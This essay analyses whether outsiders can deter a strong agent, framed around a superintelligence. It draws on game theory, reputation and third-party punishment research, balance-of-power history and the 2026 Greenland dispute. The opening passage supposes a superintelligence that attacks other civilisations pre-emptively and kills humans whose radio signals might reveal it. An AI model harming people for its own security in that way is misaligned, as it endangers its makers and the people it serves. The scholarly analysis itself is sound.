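A superintelligence that displays its kindness to observers also reveals its location. This could be fatal according to the *dark forest* hypothesis, named after a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that civilisations tend to come into large-scale conflict when they meet, so hiding and not communicating may be safest. Observers who attack everyone they find would attack a superintelligence however it had treated its makers. They make no difference to *p* − *q* unless restraint makes the superintelligence easier to find, in which case they increase *q*.

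The same fear can be a reason to attack. Suppose a superintelligence discovers another civilisation that hasn't noticed it. It estimates a 5% chance that, if it stays quiet, the other will eventually find and destroy it. A surprise attack would succeed but use up 1% of its resources, with a 2% chance that someone else would see the attack and destroy the attacker. Its expected loss is about 3% if it attacks and 5% if it waits, so it attacks. If the chance of being seen and destroyed were 10%, it would do better to stay hidden. An unseen third party can therefore protect the other civilisation if the attack would be visible.

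Mutual suspicion can lead to war even between civilisations that would both rather be left alone. Suppose the superintelligence sees a 2% chance that the other civilisation is aggressive, which is too low to justify an attack. But a peaceful civilisation might also attack out of fear, and the superintelligence puts the chance of that at another 4%. The total danger is now about 6%, which is high enough that it strikes first. The other side can reason in the same way. Thomas Schelling analysed this problem between nuclear powers as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Distance makes it worse, because a message to a civilisation 100 light years away cannot get a reply for 200 years, and by then the weaker side may have become the stronger one.

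A superintelligence that wanted to hide, unlike one that wanted a good reputation, would have no use for inspectors or public records, and it might silence human radio transmissions or kill the people who made them. But hiding while expanding is hard. As *What can we say about the cosmic host* notes, any computing system must give off waste heat. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with collectors, its heat would be visible even if people stopped broadcasting, so killing them would do little to conceal it.

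## Whether outsiders notice and remember

Outsiders, whether distant or nearby, can deter a strong agent only if they might learn what it did. They have to find out that someone was harmed, identify who did it, and still care when they next deal with the agent. In the deterrence condition, *d* is the chance of identification, while memory affects both *r*, the chance that outsiders respond, and *L*, the damage they do. Medieval guilds solved much of this problem by telling every merchant about an offence. The chain-store game assumes that each entrant knows what happened to the earlier ones.

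### Punishment among strangers

Suppose nobody keeps records. Each period, people from a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma, without learning who their partner is or what happens in other pairs. A cheat will probably never knowingly meet his victim again, and nobody else has heard of the offence.

Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) gives an example of a community that cooperates even though each member knows only his own experience. Everyone begins by cooperating, but anyone who has been cheated cheats all his later partners, who then do the same to theirs. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) call this contagion. The cheating eventually reaches the original offender, who loses the cooperation of nearly everyone.

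Cheating takes time to spread through a large population. The number of people who cheat roughly doubles each period at first, so it takes about ten periods to reach half of a population of 1,000 and about 20 to reach half of a population of one million. Suppose the offender then starts to lose 10 a period. At a discount factor of 0.8, his total loss, valued today, would be 40 if it began next period, but it is about 5 if it begins in ten periods and about 0.6 if it begins in 20. A betrayal that gains him 10 is therefore profitable in either population, unless he is more patient.

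The victims also need a reason to pass the punishment on. A patient person who has just been cheated may prefer to keep cooperating, to slow the collapse of a community he still benefits from. If enough people do this, the threat isn't credible. Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994) addresses this by making the punishment milder. Occasionally, after a random public signal, everyone stops punishing and returns to cooperating. The signal has to be rare enough that cheating still hurts the offender, but common enough that victims have less to lose by spreading the punishment.

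These pauses also help with mistakes. If punishment never stopped, one accidental betrayal would eventually end cooperation for everyone. Ellison finds that cooperation can survive small amounts of such noise and remain nearly efficient. But the same error rate does more damage in a larger population. If each person makes a mistake once in 10,000 periods, a population of 1,000 averages one mistake every ten periods, while a population of a million averages 100 every period. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* notes that Kandori's model and many later ones leave out noise. In its own model, the best outcome a community can reach depends on the amount of noise. The paper associates the benefits of community enforcement with low-stakes dealings, such as giving advice or recommending someone for a job.

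Contagion would be a poor defence against a strong agent in any case. People who can't identify the offender punish everyone they meet, so the innocent suffer as much as the guilty. An agent with a high security payoff might suffer less than its victims.

### What a record has to contain

Kandori's second result is a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence. If the community updates the labels systematically, it can sustain any outcome that benefits everyone. Only the offender is then punished, but someone has to keep the labels accurate.

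Simple records, which depend only on what a person did himself, such as how many times he has defected, are easier to keep. But such a record doesn't show whether he was cheating an honest partner or punishing a dishonest one, so punishing someone damages the punisher's own record. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (2020), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky found that these records can still support cooperation robustly if people gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator, but not if the opposite is true. The same problem could discourage third-party retaliation, because an outsider that joins an embargo may look as hostile as the state it is punishing.

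Many models therefore let observers take account of the victim's reputation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) uses one such model to compare two ways information can be missing. In each round, one player can give up *c* to give another a benefit of *b*. Everyone agrees on whether each player's reputation is good or bad. Players help those with a good reputation and refuse those with a bad one.

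If observers see only half of what players do, and a player's reputation stays the same when nobody is watching, then an act is half as likely to change a player's reputation (*d* halves in the deterrence condition), but each reputation lasts twice as long (*L* doubles). The two effects cancel exactly, so cooperation is no harder to sustain.

A bad reputation only restrains agents that stay around long enough to suffer the consequences. An agent that expects to win within a few rounds has little reason to care how long its bad reputation will last. The restraint also depends on everyone having the same opinion of the agent. If observers judge for themselves, their opinions diverge as observations become rarer, and cooperation becomes unstable.

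Now suppose instead that observers see everything but that reputations fade. A player's reputation is readable with probability *q*, and otherwise others treat him as good. A good reputation then makes a difference only when someone can read it, so helping is worthwhile only if

*q* × *b* > *c*.

If *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, outsiders must be able to read an agent's reputation more than half the time. Forgetting an offense is more harmful than failing to notice it, because outsiders who forget treat the offender as if it had never offended.

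Harsher punishment can partly make up for reputations that outsiders can't always read. Suppose players can give up 0.5 to inflict a loss of 4 on someone with a bad reputation, instead of just refusing to help him. A bad reputation now makes a player worse off by 6 whenever someone can read it, so cooperation is possible if reputations are readable more than a sixth of the time. In equilibrium everyone cooperates, so almost nobody has to punish.

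Kim and Murase conclude that costly punishment helps when observers overlook bad behaviour, but does harm when observers often give innocent people a bad reputation or when people who mean to help often fail to. In the harmful cases, punishment is so frequent that players can end up worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated.

### Why a false reputation wears away

A reputation can also disappear because observers learn the truth. In the trading game described earlier, a single act of cheating would have exposed an agent that only pretended to be bound to honesty. Outsiders usually see less conclusive evidence. If a cargo arrives damaged, the agent may have mishandled it, or a storm may have damaged it.

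Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that under such conditions an agent cannot permanently keep a false reputation for behaviour that would not be an equilibrium if everyone knew its real type. Suppose outsiders are almost certain that the agent will always be honest. They will blame a damaged cargo on the weather, so the agent can cheat now and then without much effect on its reputation. But if it keeps doing so, cargoes will arrive damaged more often than the weather would explain, and outsiders will eventually notice. The agent could keep them from learning anything only by behaving exactly as an honest agent would. But if outsiders expected that, they would ignore any damage, and the agent would then gain by cheating.

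Suppose a tenth of shipments arrive damaged under an honest agent, and a fifth under an agent that sometimes cheats. Outsiders begin 99% sure that the agent is bound to be honest. After 100 shipments, 20 of them damaged, they are only about 54% sure. After another 100 with the same result, they are between 1% and 2% sure.

This result concerns the long run, so it doesn't contradict Fudenberg and Levine's finding that a patient agent can benefit from a small initial doubt about its nature. The agent may benefit from its reputation for a long time before losing it. Even once outsiders know what the agent is, it need not turn brutal, since the threat of losing their cooperation may still restrain it, as in the folk theorem. But if the agent isn't honest by nature, outsiders can't rely indefinitely on believing that it is. A reputation can last longer if the agent's nature might change, because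 old evidence then becomes less informative and new good behaviour can restore some doubt.

### When nobody is sure who did it

Outsiders may know that an attack happened but not who was responsible. In March 2014, soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine, and Russia at first denied involvement. This problem is common with cyberattacks. In 1998 the United States blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. The culprits turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

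Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender with several possible attackers, at most one of whom can attack at a time. The defender may miss an attack, see a false alarm, or get evidence that points to the wrong attacker. It gains *y* by retaliating against the guilty party but loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one, so it retaliates only if it thinks the probability that the suspect is guilty is at least 1 − *y*.

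One aggressive attacker makes the others bolder, because it draws suspicion away from them. Suppose there are two possible attackers, A and B, and the defender retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked. Evidence pointing to B appears after 80% of B's attacks and 20% of A's. If both attack equally often, this evidence makes the defender 80% sure that B did it, and it retaliates. If A starts attacking twice as often, the same evidence makes the defender only 67% sure, so B can attack unpunished. Baliga and colleagues prove that when any attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack at least as often as before.

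An attacker can also plant evidence. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. In an extension of the model, attackers prefer to imitate a party already known to be aggressive, or one whose attacks are usually easy to identify. A reputation for aggression can therefore lead others to blame a state for attacks it didn't carry out. It can also make the state's false denials more believable, since everyone knows that others have reason to imitate it.

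Better detection can weaken deterrence. In one example, a single attacker gains one third from an attack and loses 1 whenever the defender retaliates, even if it didn't attack. Suspicious traffic appears after three quarters of attacks and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. The defender retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure that an attack occurred. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks 25% of the time, and the defender retaliates against two thirds of suspicious traffic.

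The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it after a quarter of attacks. Another half produce only suspicious traffic. When the code is missing, the defender now has more reason to suspect a false alarm. If the attacker still attacked 25% of the time, suspicious traffic without the code would make the defender only 40% sure that it had been attacked, and it would not retaliate. Retaliation after only the quarter of attacks that reveal the code isn't enough to deter an attacker that gains a third, so it attacks more often, reaching a third of the time in the new equilibrium.

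In a second example from Baliga and colleagues, two attackers, labelled Israel and Saudi Arabia, face one defender, Iran. Iran at first fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks. It then learns to detect all of them, but the newly detected ones look Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia and stops acting on it, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, Iran also becomes less sure of evidence against Israel and stops retaliating altogether. Israel then attacks at every opportunity too. Before Iran's detection improved, Israel attacked 80% of the time and Saudi Arabia 50%.

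These examples assume that the attackers know how good the defender's detection is. Other improvements always help, including reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is easy to identify. The defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. It then generally retaliates more, but sometimes less after ambiguous evidence, because attacks become rarer and a larger share of alarms are false. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) let the defender signal its ability to retaliate and find that even unreliable signals can deter an attacker in some equilibria.

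The defender in these models is the victim, but the reasoning suggests that outsiders will need stronger evidence. A victim for whom *y* is 0.25 retaliates when it is 75% sure who is guilty. An outsider gains less from punishing the culprit, and if its *y* is 0.05, it must be 95% sure. A strong agent that can't hide its guilt from the victim may therefore still create enough doubt to keep outsiders from retaliating.

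### Whether states learn from each other's past

The Melians' warning matters only if governments also draw conclusions from what they see. Some political scientists doubt that they do. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press examined crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and found no evidence that Nazi or American leaders used an opponent's record of backing down to predict what it would do next. He argued that leaders judge a threat by the power and interests behind it at the time. Ted Hopf likewise found that Soviet leaders did not treat American behaviour in peripheral regions as a guide to what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia.

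Jonathan Mercer gave a psychological explanation in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). Leaders tend to think an adversary backs down because of the situation, which may be different next time, but stands firm because of its character. On this theory, a state can gain a reputation among its adversaries for resolve but not for lacking it.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that these case studies looked for evidence of reputation in the wrong place. Long before a crisis, leaders may use an opponent's past behaviour to judge its interests, then speak only of those interests once the crisis begins. In 1982, for example, Argentina's leaders expected Britain not to fight for the Falkland Islands. Their foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, inferred from Britain's conduct over Suez in 1956 and Rhodesia that it would negotiate. This discussion took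 place before the invasion, so a historian who studied only the crisis that followed would find no direct evidence that reputation mattered. Costa Méndez was wrong, since Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the theory with data on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. For each pair of states in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. They counted a state as having a bad reputation if it had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. The measure was highest in the year after the state yielded and fell to zero over a decade. They controlled for the two states' power, alliances, political systems and distance, and for how many disputes the possible target had recently been involved in.

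| Comparison | Likelihood of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not in the past ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the state it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year (new territorial challenges only) | More than 15 times as high |
| No victory by force in the past ten years, compared with one last year | 50% higher |

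The second row, which is the most relevant to outsiders, shows that states uninvolved in the original dispute were also more likely to challenge a state that had yielded. The effect was weaker than when the analysis included the other party to that dispute. A change of leader made no clear difference. Yielding over other issues had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

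These results are strong evidence against the claim that past behaviour doesn't matter at all, but they don't show what the challengers were thinking. A government in political or economic trouble might yield this year and attract another challenger next year because both opponents can see that it is weak. Press's theory would predict the same pattern. Comparing each pair of states with itself over time gave a similar result, which rules out lasting differences between pairs as the explanation, but not temporary weakness. The large effect for territory may partly reflect rivals returning to the same quarrel. The benefit of a victory appears only when the analysis controls for how often the state gets into disputes.

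A critic replying to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security policy, accepted that a state's record probably influences its potential adversaries, but disputed that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. The statistics are consistent with both positions, because a state's record seems to influence adversaries most in disputes similar to its earlier ones.

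### The missing evidence on restraint

Nearly all of this research is on reputation for resolve, specifically whether a state that gives way attracts challengers, as the Athenians feared. Far fewer studies have tested anything like the Melians' warning.

In a War on the Rocks article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite findings that states which honour their alliances are more sought after as partners and get better terms. Paul Huth and his co-authors often found that states which had bullied an opponent in one crisis did worse in later ones, as did states that had been too conciliatory. But these studies mostly followed great powers or long-standing rivals, so the state that reacted was often the one that had been bullied rather than an outsider. The survey experiment on China's treatment of Vietnam isolated the effect of restraint towards a third party, but it did not test how governments respond.

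A better test would start with occasions when a strong state could have attacked or robbed a weak one, and compare the states that did so with similar states that held back. Researchers would then check whether uninvolved governments traded less with the aggressor, refused it military bases or formed alliances against it. They would also have to separate the effect of the aggressor's behaviour from that of its new strength, since conquering a neighbour makes a state more dangerous whatever others think of its character.

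Late discoveries could help separate the effect of reputation from that of power. Suppose investigators prove that a state secretly organised a massacre abroad ten years ago that everyone had blamed on a local militia. The announcement would not immediately change the state's power, so if uninvolved governments began to treat it differently, the change would be hard to explain by power alone. Confidential assessments written before and after the discovery would show whether officials had revised their view of the state's intentions or were only responding to public anger. If neither the assessments nor the policies changed across many such cases, Press's view would be much more convincing.

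## Whether outsiders will pay to punish someone stronger

Outsiders who know and remember what a strong agent did may still leave the punishment to others. Each outsider that retaliates gives something up, while any resulting safety benefits all of them, including those that did nothing. This *free riding* lowers *r*, the chance of retaliation, even when every outsider wants the agent to suffer.

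### Why each outsider leaves it to the others

Suppose five outsiders each gain 3 if someone successfully punishes the strong agent, because the agent will then leave them alone. Anyone who takes part loses 5. If one participant is enough, the group gains 15 and loses 5. But the one who acts ends up with 3 − 5 = −2, while the other four gain 3 each. Each outsider does better by staying out, whatever the others do, so nobody acts.

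The problem gets worse as the agent gets stronger, because punishing it takes more participants. With two, the group still gains 15 − 10 = 5. With three it breaks even, and with four or five it would do better to leave the offence unpunished. Better organisation wouldn't help then, because the outsiders would no longer have a common interest in punishing.

Now suppose the punishment needs two participants to succeed, and the group assigns two members. If one of them backs out, the punishment fails. She saves 5 but forgoes 3, so she gains 2 by backing out. A penalty of 3 for shirking is enough to make her take part if she trusts her partner to do the same. If she expects him to back out, taking part would lose her 5 for nothing, so she would rather accept the penalty. Only a penalty above 5 makes her take part whatever she expects him to do.

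The two participants still end up worse off than if nobody had acted, while the other three gain. The group can correct this by splitting the punishment's cost of 10 equally, so that each of the five pays 2 and is better off by 1.

Someone also has to penalise the shirkers, and each outsider may prefer to leave that to others too. Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, call people who abstain from costly rewards and punishments *second-order free riders*, and report that they are widely believed to be among the biggest obstacles to the evolution of punishment. Darcet and Sornette, in *Quantitative determination of the level of cooperation in the presence of punishment*, write that the rational behaviour at this second level is not to punish. But penalising a shirker can be much easier than punishing the strong agent. Excluding Bremen from the German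 trading posts took less effort than blockading Norway, and the other towns could take over Bremen's business.

Free riding can prevent punishment even when each outsider would gain by acting alone. Suppose success is worth 6 to each of the five, and one participant is again enough. Each would prefer that someone else act. If they can't agree on who will, there is an equilibrium in which each acts at random, with a probability that leaves the others indifferent between acting and staying out. Each then stays out about 96% of the time, and about 80% of the time nobody acts. With only two outsiders, nobody acts 69% of the time, so adding outsiders makes punishment less likely. One outsider with a much larger stake than the rest would solve the problem, because the others could count on it to act.

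### What people will pay to punish for a stranger

These calculations assume that outsiders care only about their own gains, but experiments suggest that many people don't. In *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), one player received 100 points and could give up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to punish the first player, who lost 3 points for each one spent. The players were anonymous students in Zurich who played only once, so the third player had nothing to gain by punishing.

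At each amount below 50 that a player could give from his 100 points, about 60% of the 22 third parties punished him. The less he gave, the more they took away. A player who gave nothing lost 42 points on average and kept 58, still 8 more than he would have had after an equal split. Players gave 24.5 points on average, close to what people give in similar experiments where nobody can punish them.

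In a second experiment, two players each had 10 points and could keep them or hand them to the other, and the experimenter tripled any points handed over. A player who kept his points while the other handed his over earned 40, compared with 30 if both cooperated. Of the 24 third parties, 46% punished a player who had exploited a cooperator. Averaged over all 24, the punishment took away about 10 points, almost exactly what he had gained by not cooperating. When both players had kept their points, only 21% punished, and each player lost less than 2 points on average.

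The second experiment suggests that envy does not fully explain why third parties punished. Envy was a possible motive in the first experiment, where a selfish player usually ended up richer than the third party. In the second, a third party started the punishment stage with 40 points, while two players who had both kept their points had 25 each, yet a fifth of third parties still paid to make those players poorer.

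Fehr and Fischbacher also compared outsiders with victims, using 92 new participants. For every 10 points a player withheld from an equal split, victims took away about 13.6 and outsiders about 6.2. Withholding points therefore left the player worse off when the victim could punish, but better off when only an outsider could. This is a problem for a target that is too weak to retaliate and must depend on outsiders. The experiment prevented two outsiders from arranging to punish each other's offenders, though real outsiders might be able to do so.

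If two outsiders had each punished as heavily as the average third party in the first experiment, they would have taken 84 points from a player who gave nothing, leaving him with 16. But each might have left the punishment to the other. In *Sanction Enforcement among Third Parties*, Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2023) treat this as the central difficulty when several third parties watch the same offence, and see sanctions between third parties as a possible remedy.

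### When the punished can hit back

The selfish players in Zurich could not retaliate when they were punished, but a strong agent usually can. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports an experiment in which groups of four played for ten periods. In each period everyone received 20 units of experimental money and chose how much to put into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor had a net loss of 0.6. After seeing what the others had contributed, members could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Anyone punished could then pay to reduce the punisher's earnings in return.

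When the computer formed new groups every period, so that players could not build relationships, participants retaliated after a quarter of the 136 punishments. Just over half of those retaliations matched the original punishment, and 13% exceeded it. By the last period, the average contribution was 3.1 units, compared with 1.8 when nobody could punish and 9.3 in a separate session where members could punish but nobody could retaliate.

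The averages over all ten periods are less clear. The 2004 paper reports an increase from 3.59 units without punishment to 3.77 with punishment and revenge, but its three session averages imply that the second figure should be about 5.0. The final version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reaches the same general conclusion. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than when nobody could punish.

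Most punishers suffered no revenge, but the possibility was enough to discourage them. Even a modest threat can matter. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the strong agent has a 50% chance of hitting back at each participant, who would then lose 4. Each participant's expected cost rises from 5 to 7, so two participants together bear an expected cost of 14 to gain the group 15. The penalty for backing out must now exceed 4 instead of 2 to keep a participant in, even if she trusts her partner.

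People might react differently to the threat of retaliation when they punish for a stranger than when they punish on their own behalf. In *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014) tested this with three players who met only once. One could take money from another, and the third could punish the taker. Third parties were much less willing to punish when the taker could retaliate. Many takers did retaliate, although they would never meet the third party again.

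Yet takers behaved just as selfishly when they could not take revenge and third parties punished more. This is hard to reconcile with any simple theory of deterrence, including the deterrence condition, because a higher *r* should reduce the number of offences. Balafoutas and colleagues call the result puzzling. Takers may have misjudged how often third parties would punish, or the punishment may have been too mild in both versions to change many decisions.

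People hit back less often when an uninvolved person punishes them than when a victim imposes the same penalty, because they tend to regard the victim's punishment as biased. Wider powers to punish can also help. Kenju Kamei and Louis Putterman found in 2015 that, in experiments where victims punish, cooperation improved when people could punish anyone for how they had used their own power to punish, instead of only taking revenge. Similarly, an outsider that joins an embargo is safer if the other outsiders will treat an attack on it as a new offence.

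### When one punisher is stronger than the rest

A party powerful enough to enforce good behaviour alone, as some writers have hoped one could, also has less to fear if it misbehaves itself. In the example with five outsiders, this party would be the one with enough at stake, or enough strength, to act without the others.

*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace, 2010) examined both possibilities in groups of four in which one member could punish more effectively than the other three. Suppose each point the strong member spends on punishment takes 6 points from the target, while each point a weak member spends takes 2. If everyone else spends one point punishing a selfish weak member, that member loses 6 + 2 + 2 = 10 points. A selfish strong member would lose only 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the same total power were divided equally, each point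 spent would take 3, and any selfish member would lose 9.

Despite this protection, the strong members contributed about as much as the others. They also punished more and earned more. *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* reports that unequal groups cooperated as well as equal ones with the same average power. This suggests that people don't automatically exploit an advantage, but the strong members had limited opportunities to do so. They could keep their own money out of the project and pay to reduce other people's earnings, but they could not take anything by force. The three weak members could also still reduce the strong member's earnings.

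Strength matters more when it forces outsiders to give up more to do the same damage. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace cite four studies in which people punished less as punishment cost them more relative to the damage it did. In one of these studies, cooperation broke down unless punishment was effective enough. In the Zurich experiments, an outsider gave up 1 to take away 3. Against a far stronger agent, an outsider might have to give up 3 to take away 1, and these results suggest that far fewer outsiders would punish on those terms.

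Laboratory stakes are also small. The average third party in Zurich would have spent about 4 Swiss francs to punish someone who gave nothing, in a session that paid about 22. Participants also stated in advance what they would do in each case, which may have made them calmer than people reacting to a real offence. The experiments show that many people will pay something to punish a wrong done to a stranger, even in secret and with no prospect of reward. But they can't show how willing people would be if punishing someone meant a war or a recession, or if a government had to justify such losses to voters.

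### Help that rises with the attacker's strength and then stops

Governments may have a more selfish reason to help a target, because an attacker that wins easily may attack them next. In *Learning it the hard way*, Grillo and Nicolò (2022) find that an outsider with this fear gives more help as the attacker grows stronger, but only up to a point, beyond which it gives none.

In their model nobody, including the attacker, knows exactly how strong the attacker is. If it attacks, the target can surrender or fight, and an outsider can send the target weapons and impose economic sanctions. Weapons improve the target's chance of winning. Sanctions don't affect the fighting, but they make it more likely that a peaceful government will replace the attacker's current, aggressive one. As in *Optimal Sanctions*, the outsider fears that a victory would make the attacker more confident. A defeat would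 make it less confident.

The target fights if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of its independence, is at least equal to what it would lose by fighting. If independence is worth 1 to it and it would lose 0.25 by fighting, it will fight without help when the attacker's expected chance of winning is at most 75%. If the outsider can't deter the attack, Grillo and Nicolò calculate that the best amount of aid lowers the attacker's chance of winning to one half, or as close to that as the outsider's limit allows.

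| Attacker's chance of winning without aid | Reduction due to aid | What the target does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Fights |
| 60% | 10 points | Fights |
| 70% | 20 points | Fights |
| 75% | 25 points | Fights |
| 80% | 0 | Surrenders |

In the last row, the target would fight if the outsider gave enough aid to cut the attacker's chance of winning by five percentage points. The outsider withholds that aid, even though it costs nothing in the model.

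The outsider prefers surrender to war because a victory would make the attacker more confident of its strength, and that would hurt the outsider more than a fall in the attacker's confidence after a defeat would help it. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that it is strong, and the outsider's loss is the square of that probability, which is 0.25. If the target surrenders without a fight, the attacker learns nothing and the loss stays at 0.25. If there is a war with even odds, the attacker's estimate might rise to 70% after a victory or fall to 30% after a defeat. The outsider would then lose 0.49 or 0.09, an average of 0.29. It therefore helps only a target that is going to fight anyway.

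The same fear limits how much aid the outsider sends once war begins. Beating a well-armed target gives an attacker better evidence of its own strength than beating a poorly armed one. Because the attacker can't observe secret aid, it would assume the outsider had sent a lot unless the outsider had publicly set a limit. In March 2022, President Joe Biden said that American forces would not fight Russia in Ukraine, which Grillo and Nicolò interpret as such a limit.

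According to the model, a weak target should convince outsiders that it will fight with or without them. Grillo and Nicolò point out that Ukraine received little military help when it lost Crimea in 2014, promoted patriotism afterward, and received far more help in 2022. That fits their theory, but Russia also attacked on a much larger scale in 2022, which gave other governments a stronger reason to act, whatever they thought of Ukraine's resolve.

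In the model, the outside world is a single actor with no direct interest in the target's survival. A protector that valued the target for its own sake might arm it even in the case in the table's last row. Grillo and Nicolò also find that if victories abroad make the attacker's government much harder to overthrow, the outsider may help even a target that would otherwise surrender. With several outsiders, free riding would make help less likely, since each could hope that another would send the weapons.

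In the model, the outsider can deter an attack when the attacker would lose enough by fighting. The outsider can then promise the target so much aid that attacking isn't worthwhile, and it never has to provide that aid. But an overwhelmingly stronger attacker loses little by fighting, and its target has little reason to resist, so there is no war in which the outsider can help.

### Coalitions against the strongest

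According to balance-of-power theory, states overcome these difficulties when the danger is great enough and combine against any power that threatens to dominate them all. Modern Europe is the theory's best example. Charles V, Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler all faced coalitions, and none of them gained lasting control of the continent.

In 2005 the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson tested the theory on alliances among Europe's great powers from 1495 to 1999. They found that the other powers tended to ally against the leading land power when it had about a third or more of the great powers' military capabilities, but not when it was weaker. Greater strength made opposition more likely in this setting, as in the upper rows of the table.

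In a second study, published in 2010, Levy and Thompson found a different pattern at sea. The more the leading naval power dominated the oceans, the fewer and smaller the coalitions against it were, and other great powers allied with it more often than against it. Their explanation is that sea powers want access to markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Navies are also poorly suited to occupying a rival's capital.

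Britain showed restraint towards other great powers while it dominated the seas, and this may have helped it avoid retaliation. But it also conquered large parts of Asia and Africa in that period, and the peoples it conquered do not count as great powers in data of this kind. The lack of a coalition against Britain suggests that strong outsiders cared more about their own safety than about what happened to weak targets.

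Europe may also be unusual. Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases from other international systems, covering more than 2,000 years. They concluded that the record does not fit any theory in which systems tend towards balance. Threatened states often failed to combine because each hoped that others would do the work of resisting. A conqueror's ability to dominate the system also depended on whether it could govern what it had taken.

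The rise of Qin, the state that unified China, shows how free riding can help a conqueror. Between 230 and 221 BC, Qin destroyed its six main rivals one after another. Qi, the farthest from Qin, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell. The ancient historian Sima Qian says that Qin had bribed Qi's chief minister, who advised the king not to prepare for war or help his neighbours. When Qin's army arrived, Qi surrendered without a battle.

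These studies do not directly contradict each other, because Levy and Thompson counted alliances while Wohlforth and colleagues asked whether one power came to dominate, and states can form a coalition and still lose. Like the merchants' embargoes, coalitions tend to form only after deterrence has failed. Louis XIV knew what had happened to the Habsburgs, and Hitler had fought in the war that ended Wilhelm II's reign, but neither was deterred.

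### The dispute over Greenland in January 2026

In January 2026 the United States pressed Denmark, a much weaker ally, to give up Greenland, and other European governments had to decide how much to risk on Denmark's behalf. Greenland is a self-governing Danish territory with about 57,000 inhabitants. President Donald Trump argued that Russia or China might gain control there if the United States did not own it. On 6 January the White House said that using the military was always an option. After talks in Washington on 14 January failed to settle the dispute, several European countries sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland to join a Danish-led exercise.

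They were far too few to stop an invasion, but an attack would have endangered them and directly involved their governments. This is the purpose of what Thomas Schelling called a trip wire.

On 17 January Trump threatened tariffs against Denmark and seven countries that had sent personnel: Norway, Sweden, Finland, Germany, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The tariffs would start at 10% on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June, and stay in place until they reached a deal for the purchase of Greenland. Like the punished players in the experiments, he was retaliating against third parties that had sided with the target, although they had not yet punished him.

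The European Union already had a retaliatory package from an earlier trade dispute, covering €93 billion of American goods. It had suspended the package, but the suspension was due to expire in early February. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for the EU to use its *anti-coercion instrument*, a law that allows it to restrict a foreign country's access to European markets in response to economic pressure. The European Parliament halted approval of a trade agreement with the United States. Outside the EU, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, criticised the threat but played down the idea of retaliatory tariffs.

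On 21 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force. Later that day, after meeting NATO secretary general Mark Rutte, he announced the framework of a future deal on Greenland and the Arctic and withdrew the tariff threat. Denmark had not agreed to give up the island. The EU then kept its own tariffs on hold, and American, Danish and Greenlandic officials began further talks.

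The sequence is what one would expect if the threat of retaliation had worked. The EU also sets tariffs for all its members together, so no member could have free-ridden by keeping its own tariffs low to win American favour. The medieval merchants had no such safeguard, and Kampen won privileges by trading with Bruges during the Hansa's embargo. EU members could still have disagreed about whether to retaliate, and those less exposed to the American threat had less reason to accept a trade war.

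But other things besides retaliation might have changed Trump's mind. The S&P 500 fell by about 2% on 20 January, the first day of US stock trading after the tariff threat. In April 2025, Trump had paused much larger tariffs after turmoil in the bond market, before the EU had imposed any in reply. Republicans in Congress had also objected to taking Greenland by force. And the United States had less to gain from owning Greenland than the dispute suggested, because a 1951 agreement already allowed it to operate military bases there. Trump may have decided that a deal on Arctic security gave him most of what he wanted, or he may have made an extreme demand from the start to get a better offer.

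Some of these explanations overlap. Investors may have sold shares partly because they expected Europe to retaliate, in which case the European threat caused some of the market pressure. It is hard to separate the two using share prices, because the tariff threat and the first European responses both came over a long weekend when American exchanges were closed. Confidential White House assessments would be better evidence, especially if they estimated the damage from European tariffs separately from the damage from the American tariffs themselves.

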